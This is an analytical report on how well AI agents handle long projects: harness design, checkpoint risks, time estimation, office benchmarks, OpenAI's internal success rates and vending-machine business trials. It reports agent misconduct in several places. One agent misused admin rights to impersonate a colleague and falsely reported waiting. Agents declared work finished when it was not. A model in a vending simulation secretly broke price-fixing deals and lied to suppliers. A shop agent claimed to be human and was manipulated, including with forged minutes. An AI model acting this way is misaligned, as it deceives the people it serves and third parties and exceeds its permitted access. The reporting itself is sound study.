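Suppose a wholesaler wants a group of agents to replace its old ordering program. The harness might take the work through seven stages:

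| Stage | What it passes on | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | The goal, the limits and the tests for acceptance | Nobody writes down a rule that everyone in the office knows |
| Split | A list of parts and how they connect | Two parts rely on different assumptions |
| Assign | A brief for each agent | The brief garbles the task |
| Test | Finished parts with their test results | The tests miss the fault |
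| Merge | One combined program | Parts that worked separately conflict |
| Record | What is done, what failed and why | The record lists unfinished work as done |
| Resume | Saved files, notes and a log of outside actions | The new agent repeats an action or trusts a false note |

Many faults appear where the parts meet. One agent might store a price of £12.50 as 1250 pence, while the agent writing the invoice code assumes the figure is in pounds. Both parts pass their tests because each agent wrote test data to fit its own assumption, but the merged program bills the customer £1,250. Stating the unit in the specification would prevent this, and a test that runs one order through both parts would catch it.

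Splitting the work among agents also doesn't reduce the time in proportion to their number. If 20 hours of a 100-hour job have to happen in sequence, ten agents need at least 20 + 80/10 = 28 hours, and no number of agents can finish in under 20. Merging the parts and repairing conflicts takes additional time.

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents, which give a rough idea of where such teams go wrong. In 58 runs, the fault began while agents were planning or carrying out the work. In 13, it began before they had started, mostly because a manager agent gave its team a garbled or different task. Only 14 faults began during checking, recovery or the final handover. These teams mostly answered research questions, so agents doing a month of programming might fail at other stages.

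### Software that comes with its own tests

In early 2026, agents wrote a web browser and a C compiler, and took four days to port the game SimCity to a new platform. Cotra estimates that people working alone would need many weeks or months for projects like these. She concludes that agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software, compared with METR's 50% horizon of about 12 hours for the best model at the time. The resulting programs had flaws but were better than most people expected.

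A C compiler suits this kind of work because C has a published standard and working compilers already exist for comparison. If a test program prints 7 with the new compiler and 8 with an established one, an agent has found a likely bug without asking anybody. The harness can give each failing test to a free agent, and the list of failing tests also shows what work remains. An agent that joins late can run the tests instead of relying on another agent's notes. Browsers also have public standards, and anyone converting a game can compare the new version with the original.

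People therefore contributed a lot to these projects before work on them began, by writing the standards and the earlier programs. The wholesaler has no such material for a new ordering program. Somebody has to decide what happens when a customer returns half of a discounted order, and the old program may handle it in a way the staff dislike.

Agents can fail to reproduce a program even when they have a working original. ProgramBench gives an agent a compiled program and its documentation and requires the agent to write a new program that behaves the same way. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses it in some experiments because the best agents still can't complete many of its tasks.

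### Independent checking

A second agent isn't an independent checker if it relies on the same mistaken information as the first. Suppose 100 finished parts contain ten faults, and a checker catches 80% of the faults it can detect. If it can detect all ten, it leaves two. But if five come from an error in the specification that both agents read, the checker can't detect those five, and it leaves six. Adding a second checker that reads the same specification barely helps, because the five shared faults remain.

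Wang and colleagues found an incorrect verification in 44 of their 95 runs. The original fault was a poor decision in 16 of the 44, an invented fact or result in another 16, and a corrupted handover in six. The rest came from misread results or faulty instructions. A checker that only confirms that the answer follows from the agent's notes would miss most of these faults. It also needs the user's original request and the raw results.

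The study also judged which safeguards could have reached each fault:

| Safeguard | Share of runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the worker ignored | 74% |
| Goals and limits fixed in writing at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the actual files or web pages before acting | 43% |
| Rules for stopping an agent that makes no progress | 40% |
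| Recording a source for every stored fact | 38% |

A language model assigned the study's labels. It judged requiring a source to be the most direct safeguard in 20 runs, more than any other safeguard, because it would have stopped many of the invented facts. Some agents had passed a tool a placeholder, such as a made-up file path, and the tool had still reported success. Nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place, and the study doesn't show how often a safeguard would reject correct work.

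### Why restoring an agent doesn't undo a payment

A harness saves checkpoints so that the agent can resume work after a crash. Each checkpoint is a copy of the agent's record and files at a particular moment. Restoring it returns the agent to that moment but does not change anything outside the harness.

Suppose a harness saves a checkpoint at 10:00, the agent pays a supplier £4,000 at 10:02, and the server crashes at 10:03. The restored agent's record ends at 10:00, before the payment, so the agent pays the bill again. Wang and colleagues cite two studies that found agents restored by current systems can repeat actions this way, including payments.

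Ordinary software avoids paying a bill twice after a restart by attaching a unique key to each payment request. If the bank receives the same key twice, it ignores the second request. This is less reliable with an agent, because the model writes the request again from scratch after the restart. It may change the payment reference or split the bill into two instalments, and a key computed from the request's wording would no longer match.

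A safer harness would base the key on the supplier's invoice number and log the payment before sending it. After a restart, it would check the payment's status with the bank before letting the agent continue. Emails are harder to handle because they can't be recalled once a customer has read them. The agent can only send a correction, and it needs a record of the first email to do that. The harness can require a person's approval before actions like these.

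Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent used its administrator rights to rename its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have removed its false belief about the message, but its account would still have had the wrong name. In 92 of the 95 failed runs, agents did nothing that affected a shared or outside system, so the study can't show how common such damage is.

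### Separating oversight from the work

A harness can also divide a task by role. In COMPASS, a harness that Wan, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, tested on research questions, three agents share one task:

- The main agent searches, uses tools and works towards an answer.
- The "Meta-Thinker" watches for loops, misused tools and signs that the task is finished. It can call for a new plan, a check or a stop.
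- The "Context Manager" combines the notes, the latest work and the Meta-Thinker's instruction into a short brief, and the main agent continues from that.

The table shows the percentage of questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly on the first attempt. BrowseComp questions require finding obscure facts on the web, GAIA questions require research with several tools, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many subjects.

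| Harness | BrowseComp | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with search and browsing | 16.8 | 58.6 | 14.8 |
| One agent that also has tools for reviewing its reasoning and managing its context | 29.8 | 63.1 | 28.4 |
| Best of three other harnesses with several agents or repeated refinement | 31.8 | 65.5 | 28.6 |
| COMPASS | 35.4 | 67.8 | 31.7 |

COMPASS more than doubled the simplest agent's score on two of the tests. A single agent achieved most of that gain once it had tools for reviewing its reasoning and managing its context. Giving these jobs to separate agents added another 3 to 6 points. COMPASS beat the best competing harness by only 2 to 4 points, and some of that could come from the extra computing that additional agents use.

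Wan and colleagues also had a language model judge the agents' decisions to continue or change course. Single agents tended to persist with approaches that had failed. The other multi-agent systems changed course more readily, but also gave up on approaches that were working. COMPASS balanced the two better, which fits the idea that an overseer with its own context can notice a dead end that the worker no longer sees.

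### Whether agents can plan their own time

A manager agent has to decide which jobs to start first and how long to wait for them. Models lack an internal clock, so they must infer the time from timestamps and tool results.

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models to predict how long they would take on 68 short tasks. GPT-5's typical estimate was six times too long, apparently because it gave times that would suit a person. It also assumed that tasks labelled as harder would take longer, and in 11 pairs where the opposite was true, it identified the slower task only twice. In a smaller test on six tasks that required tools, estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10.

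Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested newer models on 222 longer tasks, each model in its developer's own harness. Forecasts were still mostly too long, but by less than in the earlier study. The typical error was a factor of 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of the improvement.

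They also asked each agent to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours:

| Agent | Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | Increase in running time when the request was 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly worked until it considered the task finished, however long it was asked to work. The requested time had more effect on open-ended tasks, where there was always something left to improve. On one of these, Fable worked for 3.6 minutes when asked to work for 10, and for about an hour when asked to work for 150 minutes.

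Agents that stopped on time didn't always use the time well. In 158 Astra runs with readable records, the agent re-checked earlier work near the end in 74, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep until the time was up. When the requested time was about 16 times longer, scores stayed the same on nearly two-thirds of tasks and rose on about a quarter. But stopping early can lower scores substantially. Fable scored 36% on one computer task when asked to spend 15 minutes, and 100% when asked to spend an hour.

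A harness can easily fix part of this. Agents could say quite accurately how long a finished task had taken if their record contained timestamps, and a tool that reported elapsed time made their answers almost exact. Without time clues, Sol's typical error grew from 7% to more than a factor of five. Logging the duration of every job could also help the manager agent make its next forecast. Only four of the 222 tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours, so it is unclear how well agents would divide up a month.

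### The budget at which people become better value

Agents are usually cheap on tasks they can finish. Redwood Research estimates that the best models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks at the models' 50% horizon. But on work with no fixed end, such as making a program faster, an agent may run out of good ideas while people continue to find them.

METR (2026) proposed measuring this with an "expenditure horizon". If *A*(*x*) is the improvement an agent achieves with a budget of *x* dollars and *H*(*x*) is what people achieve with the same budget, the expenditure horizon is the budget *x*\* at which the two are equal:

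*A*(*x*\*) = *H*(*x*\*)

Below *x*\* the agent achieves more for the money, and above it people do. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples it can reach, so running it a second time doesn't double the harvest. People can also reach some of the higher apples.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews with two leading contestants and a language model's estimates to calculate that people needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1% improvement. It then had six models continue from a record set in March 2026, spending up to $10,000 on each run over five days.

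The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, but described most of their work as "fiddling with knobs". People had put in labour worth about $250,000 over the whole contest.

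The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Once an agent's progress has levelled off, its horizon is roughly its total percentage improvement multiplied by what it costs people to achieve a 1% improvement. An improvement of 1.3% at $2,500 per 1% gives a horizon of about $3,300. The measure is therefore better for comparing models than for setting a budget. A company that could use both agents and people should also switch to people before its spending reaches the horizon, as soon as another dollar spent on them would achieve more than another dollar spent on the agent.

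These figures probably understate what the latest models can do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Newer models also do well against skilled people on METR's own optimisation tasks, though those tasks hadn't been through two years of public competition.

The trial also didn't test people working with agents, though most research teams would use them that way. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast. Everyone had AI help, so the pilot doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working alone.

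### How much depends on the model and how much on the harness

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change only the model or only the harness. METR's NanoGPT trial changed the model and kept the harness, and the horizon rose from zero for the oldest models to $3,300 for Opus 4.8. METR thinks its harness was inefficient, because experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. It expects a better harness would have reached the same improvements for less money, but would not have made the largest improvement much bigger.

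In AgentTime, the model also mattered more than the harness. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable 5.1 and Astra in each other's harnesses and measured how strongly running time followed the requested time. A value of 1 means doubling the requested time doubles the running time, and 0 means the requested time has no effect.

| Model | In Claude Code | In Codex, OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
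| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Changing the model made a difference of about 0.7, and changing the harness made a difference of about 0.15.

In the COMPASS results, by contrast, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash with a better harness outscored the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three tests. On BrowseComp, Flash scored 26.1% with COMPASS, while Pro scored 16.8% with search alone.

| Model | Search and browsing only | COMPASS |
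|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.8% | 35.4% |

Even complete results like these don't establish a single figure for the model's share of the improvement. Going from the weakest combination to the strongest adds 23.3 points. The model accounts for 4.7 of them (20%) if it changes first, and 9.3 (40%) if the harness changes first. The stronger model gained more from the better harness, so part of the improvement requires both. The two models are also closely related, and a comparison between models released years apart would give the model a larger share.

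None of these experiments measured a time horizon in hours. To find out how much of the rise from one hour to 27 since March 2025 came from models and how much from harnesses, researchers would have to run the best model from March 2025 in today's harness, and today's best model in a March 2025 harness, on the same tasks.

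## Performance on real office and research tasks

Most evidence so far comes from software tasks that a program can score. An office task of the same length may depend on old emails, a badly designed web form and a colleague who changes the requirements halfway through. Agents have done much worse on such tasks, even when the work takes a person only an hour or two and the goal is already set.

### Computer work across several applications

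XLANG Lab and its collaborators built *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) to test agents on this kind of work. Its 108 tasks include filing an expense claim, completing purchase orders and rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing. The agent sees screenshots of a desktop computer and can click, type or run code. The developers made working copies of services such as email, banking and team chat so they could control their contents. In some tasks, new messages arrive while the agent is working, and in others the agent has to ask a simulated user for missing information.

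Two annotators estimated how long each task would take a skilled person, each choosing a range such as 10 to 30 minutes or 2 to 5 hours. The final estimate is the geometric mean of the midpoints of the two ranges. For example, if one annotator chose 1 to 2 hours and the other chose 2 to 5, the midpoints would be 90 and 210 minutes and the estimate would be 137 minutes. The median estimate is about 1.6 hours. These estimates are less precise than METR's timings of real attempts.

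The tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints each. Programs check most of them by examining the final state of the files and websites, and a language model judges the rest, which account for about 12% of the total score. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. With up to 500 steps per task, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available points.

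The published results by task length leave out Opus 4.8 but cover three other leading models:

| Estimated human time | Number of tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24% | 20% | 12% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19% | 19% | 14% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 17% | 17% | 8% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 163 minutes to 6 hours | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

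Success falls as tasks get longer, but the low scores on the shortest tasks are more surprising. None of these models completed even a quarter of the tasks under 45 minutes, so their 50% horizons on this kind of work must be under 45 minutes. On METR's software tasks, the low end of the 50% horizon range for the older Claude Opus 4.6 was about 5 hours. The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they seem, because an agent with a true success rate of 16% would have a 5% chance of failing all 17 tasks.

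GPT-5.5 completed about as many tasks with a limit of 150 steps as with a limit of 500. The researchers had GPT-5.5 label what happened in each run and had people verify the labels. In 83% of its own runs, GPT-5.5 stopped or declared the task finished while important work remained or without checking the result properly. In 48% it departed from the instructions or lost track of a constraint. No model spent more than 7% of its effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

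The test itself may also have lowered the scores. 43% of GPT-5.5's runs were labeled as having a plausible mismatch between the agent's work and what the environment or the scoring program registered, for example because a website session had expired. Relying on screenshots also causes failures that have little to do with the length of the work. On one travel site, a pop-up advertisement kept moving, so its close button was no longer where the agent clicked.

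The expense claim is closer to ordinary office work. The agent had to claim expenses for a conference and a talk by following a policy document, matching receipts to bank records and finding the traveller's employee number in an earlier claim. It took 493 steps across five applications and submitted a claim that scored 0.76 out of 1. The claim had the wrong location for some daily allowances and was missing a few receipt images. An accounts department would probably have sent it back, so the strict pass mark is reasonable here. However, correcting the claim would have taken a person much less time than starting again.

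Failures also make the work expensive. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt and about $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per attempt and $200 per completed task. These figures exclude the cost of checking which attempts succeeded. All the scores date from June 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, so today's best agents may do considerably better.

### Tests built on professional work

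Other tests start from work that people are paid to do. In February 2025, OpenAI introduced SWE-Lancer, which uses more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelancing site Upwork. The jobs included fixing bugs and making higher-level management decisions. Futurism's *OpenAI Researchers Find That Even the Best AI Is "Unable To Solve the Majority" of Coding Problems* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most of the three models tested, but most of its answers were wrong. The models could fix surface-level faults but often failed to find their causes in larger projects. The longest time horizon in METR's measurements was then about an hour, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

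The Vals benchmark covers finance, coding, law and tax, and weights each field by its share of the US economy. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* reports accuracies of 68.9% for Gemini 4 Argon, 67.0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 63.1% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores are far higher than those on *OSWORLD 2.0*, but the tests differ too much for the gap to measure a year's progress or the difficulty of office software. An average across professions also doesn't give a time horizon, because an agent might reach 69% by answering nearly all the short questions and failing most of the long ones.

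### OpenAI's records of its own research

A company that uses agents every day can measure success on work it actually needs. OpenAI published estimates of this kind in November 2026 for tasks that its research staff had given to agents. The agents had to complete the tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

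Success depended at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run but 35% of requests to launch one. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports success on 72% of technical questions and 29% of requests to build environments for training or testing models. The lowest success rate was 25%, for writing code for the systems that run finished models. For broader categories of work, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

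These figures come from everyday use, so nobody wrote a scoring program for each task in advance. In its September report, OpenAI described using an agent to classify its staff's sessions with coding agents. OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a person and counted successes only among tasks for which the classifier could find evidence of the outcome, leaving out uncertain cases. It revised the method for its November report.

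Leaving out uncertain tasks can shift the measured success rate in either direction. Suppose the classifier can't determine the outcome of a fifth of the tasks and finds that agents succeeded on 46% of the rest. The true success rate could be anywhere from 37%, if agents failed all the uncertain tasks, to 57%, if they succeeded on all of them.

Human help matters a great deal on the longer tasks. In the six months before the September report, staff had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Such help partly explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an "automated research intern" able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Its definition of an intern allows for human direction, whereas the November success rates do not.

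The tasks also changed between March and October, and OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may reflect what its staff chose to delegate. For example, agents with fixed success rates of 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks would go from 36% to 57% overall if monitoring grew from a fifth of the work to three-fifths.

OpenAI's September report supports this concern, because monitoring and technical help, which both have high success rates, were among the uses that had grown notably since January. But staff were also delegating more complex work over time, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. A fair comparison would give the agents of March and October the same sample of requests. The published averages can't separate the two effects, though a doubling within one length band probably includes some real improvement, given how quickly the same generation of models improved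 on METR's fixed tasks.

### Minutes at work, hours on benchmarks

Ramez Naam uses these company records to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that agents complete 80% of tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and about 9 minutes long at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark and the models' scores on other tests are roughly 9 hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and 6 hours for Google (41 times as long). Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

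The success rates that OpenAI published allow a rough check, because rates at two task lengths are enough to fit METR's curve. Taking 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours as the middle of OpenAI's two length bands gives the following:

| Success rates used | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March: 23% and 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October: 46% and 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| October, with 32% instead of 35% on the longer tasks | 2.3 hours | 28 minutes |
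| October, if a tenth of the requests were impossible | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |

The second row happens to match Naam's figure, although Naam used more data and a different calculation. It supports the claim that the 80% horizon is a matter of minutes. But in the third row, a change of 3 percentage points on one group of tasks lengthens the 80% horizon by about 70%, while the 50% horizon hardly changes. The 80% horizon is this sensitive because it depends on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours.

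Measuring the horizon at 80% success also explains much of the apparent slow growth. On these figures, the 80% horizon grew by only about 30% from March to October, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. The 50% horizon therefore doubled every five months, which is slower than the 3.6 months METR found on its own tasks but still fast. The 80% horizon may have grown more slowly because some requests fail whatever their length, due to ambiguous instructions or broken tools. Such failures limit success on short tasks even as agents improve on long ones.

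If a tenth of all requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, and if a fifth are impossible, it has to complete all the rest. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or unsolvable requests and faulty tools, so the 16 minutes already includes a correction of this kind. But ambiguous requests are part of real work. A good employee would often notice the ambiguity and ask, and an agent that guesses wrong has failed at something the job requires.

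METR and OpenAI may also be measuring time differently. METR times people who are new to the code, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours for a newcomer would be between 18 and 65 minutes for a maintainer. At one end of that range, METR's figure would almost match Naam's.

Naam accepts that timing matters but puts its effect at no more than tenfold, which leaves a gap of about three- or fourfold unexplained. How much of the whole gap timing explains depends on whose time OpenAI's classifier estimated. OpenAI's September report describes the figure only as the time a human would take. If the classifier estimated a newcomer's time, timing explains almost none of the gap. OpenAI could settle this by timing both new and experienced staff on a random sample of the tasks.

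Task selection affects both METR's and OpenAI's results. METR has to choose tasks that it can score, which favours agents. OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to delegate, and they probably avoid some they expect an agent to fail. OpenAI's 46% is therefore not the share of all two-to-four-hour research work that agents could do. That share would probably fall if it included choosing what to investigate. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the original researchers rejected both papers that agents wrote on their questions.

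The Google figure is harder to assess. Naam read it from a chart that Google published with its newest model. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the horizon is growing. Naam describes adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards but not Google's, so the difference between 16 and 9 minutes may not mean that OpenAI's agents are better. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model, concludes that parts of AI research are becoming automated, but that people remain involved and agents haven't significantly sped up the whole process. This fits Naam's view that success on separate tasks doesn't amount to automated research.

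Naam is right that a 27-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean an agent can reliably do 27-hour tasks in an office. The evidence for a 30- or 40-fold gap is much weaker, because an unknown part of the gap comes from comparing newcomers' time with experts' time and from using the success rate most sensitive to faulty requests. At 50% success, OpenAI's agents have a horizon of a few hours on the company's own work, and that horizon seems to be growing quickly.

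### Work that passes its tests but not its reviewers

Different definitions of success could explain much of the remaining gap. Software maintainers who reviewed agents' work for METR would have rejected about half of the code changes that had passed automatic tests. A change can pass the tests and still be hard to read, break something the tests don't cover, or ignore the project's conventions. Maintainers care about these problems because they will have to work with the code for years.

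An agent with a 27-hour horizon should pass the tests on about 87% of METR's current three-hour tasks. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work here too, they would accept the agent's work on about 43% of the tasks. That is close to OpenAI's 46% for tasks of two to four hours. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the tasks and models differ, but stricter reviewing alone could produce a gap of this size. The agent would also have no 80% horizon, because even an agent that passes every test would succeed only 50% of the time, however short the task.

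An agent's work can be useful even if it is rejected. A maintainer might need two minutes to rename a badly named variable or two days to replace a design that can't be extended. Both are failures in a count of rejections. For an employer, the more useful measure is the skilled time needed to make the work acceptable.

Automatic tests are most trustworthy when they can compare results with a good existing program. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software but can't judge if the science is right* describes eight projects in which scientists used agents to update or rewrite research software. One team rebuilt a program of more than 20,000 lines that finds where short genetic sequences belong in a genome. The new version gave the same result as the old one in 99.8% of cases on single-ended reads, one of two common types of genetic data. Another project combined 15 quality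 checks into one program and cut the processing time for a large dataset from more than 15 hours to 15 minutes.

Even in these projects, much of the scientists' work moved from writing code to checking it, because agents couldn't reliably tell whether their results were scientifically correct. Comparing a new program with an old one shows where they differ, but it can't catch errors they share. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's researchers say they also have to supervise agents closely, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. A classifier that judges a task soon after it ends could count some of this work as successful.

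Yet OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily and value them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports an internal survey in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer combined with a model from 2024. They can value agents highly even if the agents fail at more than half of the longer tasks, because delegating can save time at quite low success rates. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours and a failed attempt leaves nothing worth keeping. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time saves 83 minutes on average, so delegating is worthwhile if writing the request and checking the result take less than that. At the 25% success rate for code that runs finished models, the limit is 45 minutes. This calculation assumes the researcher catches every failure.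 A mistake that gets through could waste far more than three hours, particularly if other people build on it before anyone notices.

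## Planning projects and running businesses

OpenAI's researchers decide whether a task is worth doing before they give it to an agent. Deciding what is worth doing is much of a manager's job, and it is harder to test than carrying out a task. Agents can now keep a simple simulated business profitable for a year. They have also run small shops profitably, with a lot of help from their operators. They are much worse at planning a research project.

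### What management adds to execution

A manager has to set priorities. The manager of a 20-person company might have one free week to spend on a late supplier, an unhappy customer or the search for a cheaper office. The manager has no test for comparing the three, and the best choice may become clear only months later. An agent with an assigned task doesn't face this problem because whoever wrote the request has already made the choice.

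To delegate the work, a manager then has to write a clear brief and decide how closely to check the result. Suppose checking a report takes one hour and catches any mistake that would otherwise take 20 hours to repair. Checking is worthwhile if more than 5% of reports contain such a mistake. The manager has to estimate that rate for each worker, often from a few examples, and update the estimate as workers improve or take on harder jobs.

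Plans also go wrong, and the manager then has to judge whether the problem can be fixed or the project should stop. A manager who misjudges this either drops a good idea or spends time that another idea needed. Much of the work can't be checked against a known answer. Someone reading a proposal for a new product, for example, has to know what a good proposal looks like and which of its faults are serious. Jaques put a first-line manager's longest tasks at three months to a year, so poor judgement can stay hidden for most of that time.

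### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, created Vending-Bench to test whether an agent could run a small business without losing track of it. Agents in the first version, from 2025, misread delivery dates, forgot orders they had placed and got stuck in loops. One such mistake can easily cause others. An agent that wrongly believes its drinks have arrived will try to stock the vending machine with goods it doesn't have, and may then spend days investigating the wrong problem.

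In the current version, the agent runs the business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that Andon Labs used lessons from real shops to make the simulation messier. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, manage stock and set prices, while sales vary with the weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or switch the goods after agreeing a deal. Others deliver late or fail altogether, and customers ask for refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

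*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and goes bankrupt after missing ten days' fees. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and produces 60 to 100 million tokens, but the context window holds only 69,000. The agent can see roughly a thousandth of what it has written at a time, and needs notes and reminders for the rest.

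This tests memory harder than it tests management. The messages average between 8 and 16 a day over the 365 days. The agent usually finds out within days whether a price was too high or a supplier was dishonest, and it can often correct the mistake with its next order. The simulated year consists mostly of these short cycles, with few decisions like signing a lease or hiring an employee, whose results can take months to appear.

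Newer models handle the short cycles well. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on Vending-Bench 2. In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete with one another. Each ran a vending machine on a busy San Francisco street for a simulated year, and they could email one another under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

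Opus 5 earned its top score partly by cheating its rivals. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that the model signed price-fixing agreements while secretly lowering its own prices, broke 11 agreements in total and lied to suppliers. An agent has to keep track of a promise to exploit it, so this wasn't a loss of coherence. But the final balance reflects only the consequences of dishonesty that the simulation includes. In a real market, suppliers could warn one another or sue, and price-fixing is a crime in many countries. The same conduct could ruin a business that depends on its reputation.

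### Shops in real offices

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the idea with real goods and customers in 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend. According to The Decoder, an agent named Claudius, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran a self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a month. The shop had a fridge and an iPad for payments. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, Claudius was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers through the office's chat system.

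Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a shop, because the agent made too many mistakes. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money over the month, and employees persuaded it to sell products, notably tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the experiment's second phase, also describes an earlier episode in which Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

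Claudius had a clear goal but didn't apply it consistently, and it sold at a loss when someone gave it a friendly reason to make an exception. This wasn't mainly a failure of memory. A persuasive customer asks for a discount during the conversation, but the loss appears in the accounts only later. A human shopkeeper faces the same pressure, though few would keep giving discounts to customers who were openly testing them.

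In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius software for keeping track of customers, and the business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* attributes the improvement to more powerful models and better tools, but reports that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained.

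Anthropic changed the harness throughout, with no clear boundary between the phases, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from better models. The changes were also a form of human help, because Anthropic's staff did at least part of the work of finding out why the shop was losing money and reorganising it. A business owner would have to count the staff's time as a cost.

In a trial at the offices of The Wall Street Journal, one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000 and, as Futurism reports, went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The newspaper's staff were trying to derail the business, and one journalist showed the agent running the kiosk forged board minutes that suspended the chief executive's power to approve decisions. A second agent gives little protection against forgery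 unless it can check documents with someone outside the conversation.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that agents decide what to stock, how much to charge and which suppliers to use. When an agent asks, Andon Labs helps with ordering and physical tasks such as restocking, for a fee. The agents therefore delegate, but to a contractor that wants the experiment to work. They don't have to choose between job applicants, settle a quarrel or notice that a good employee is about to leave.

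### Planning a research project

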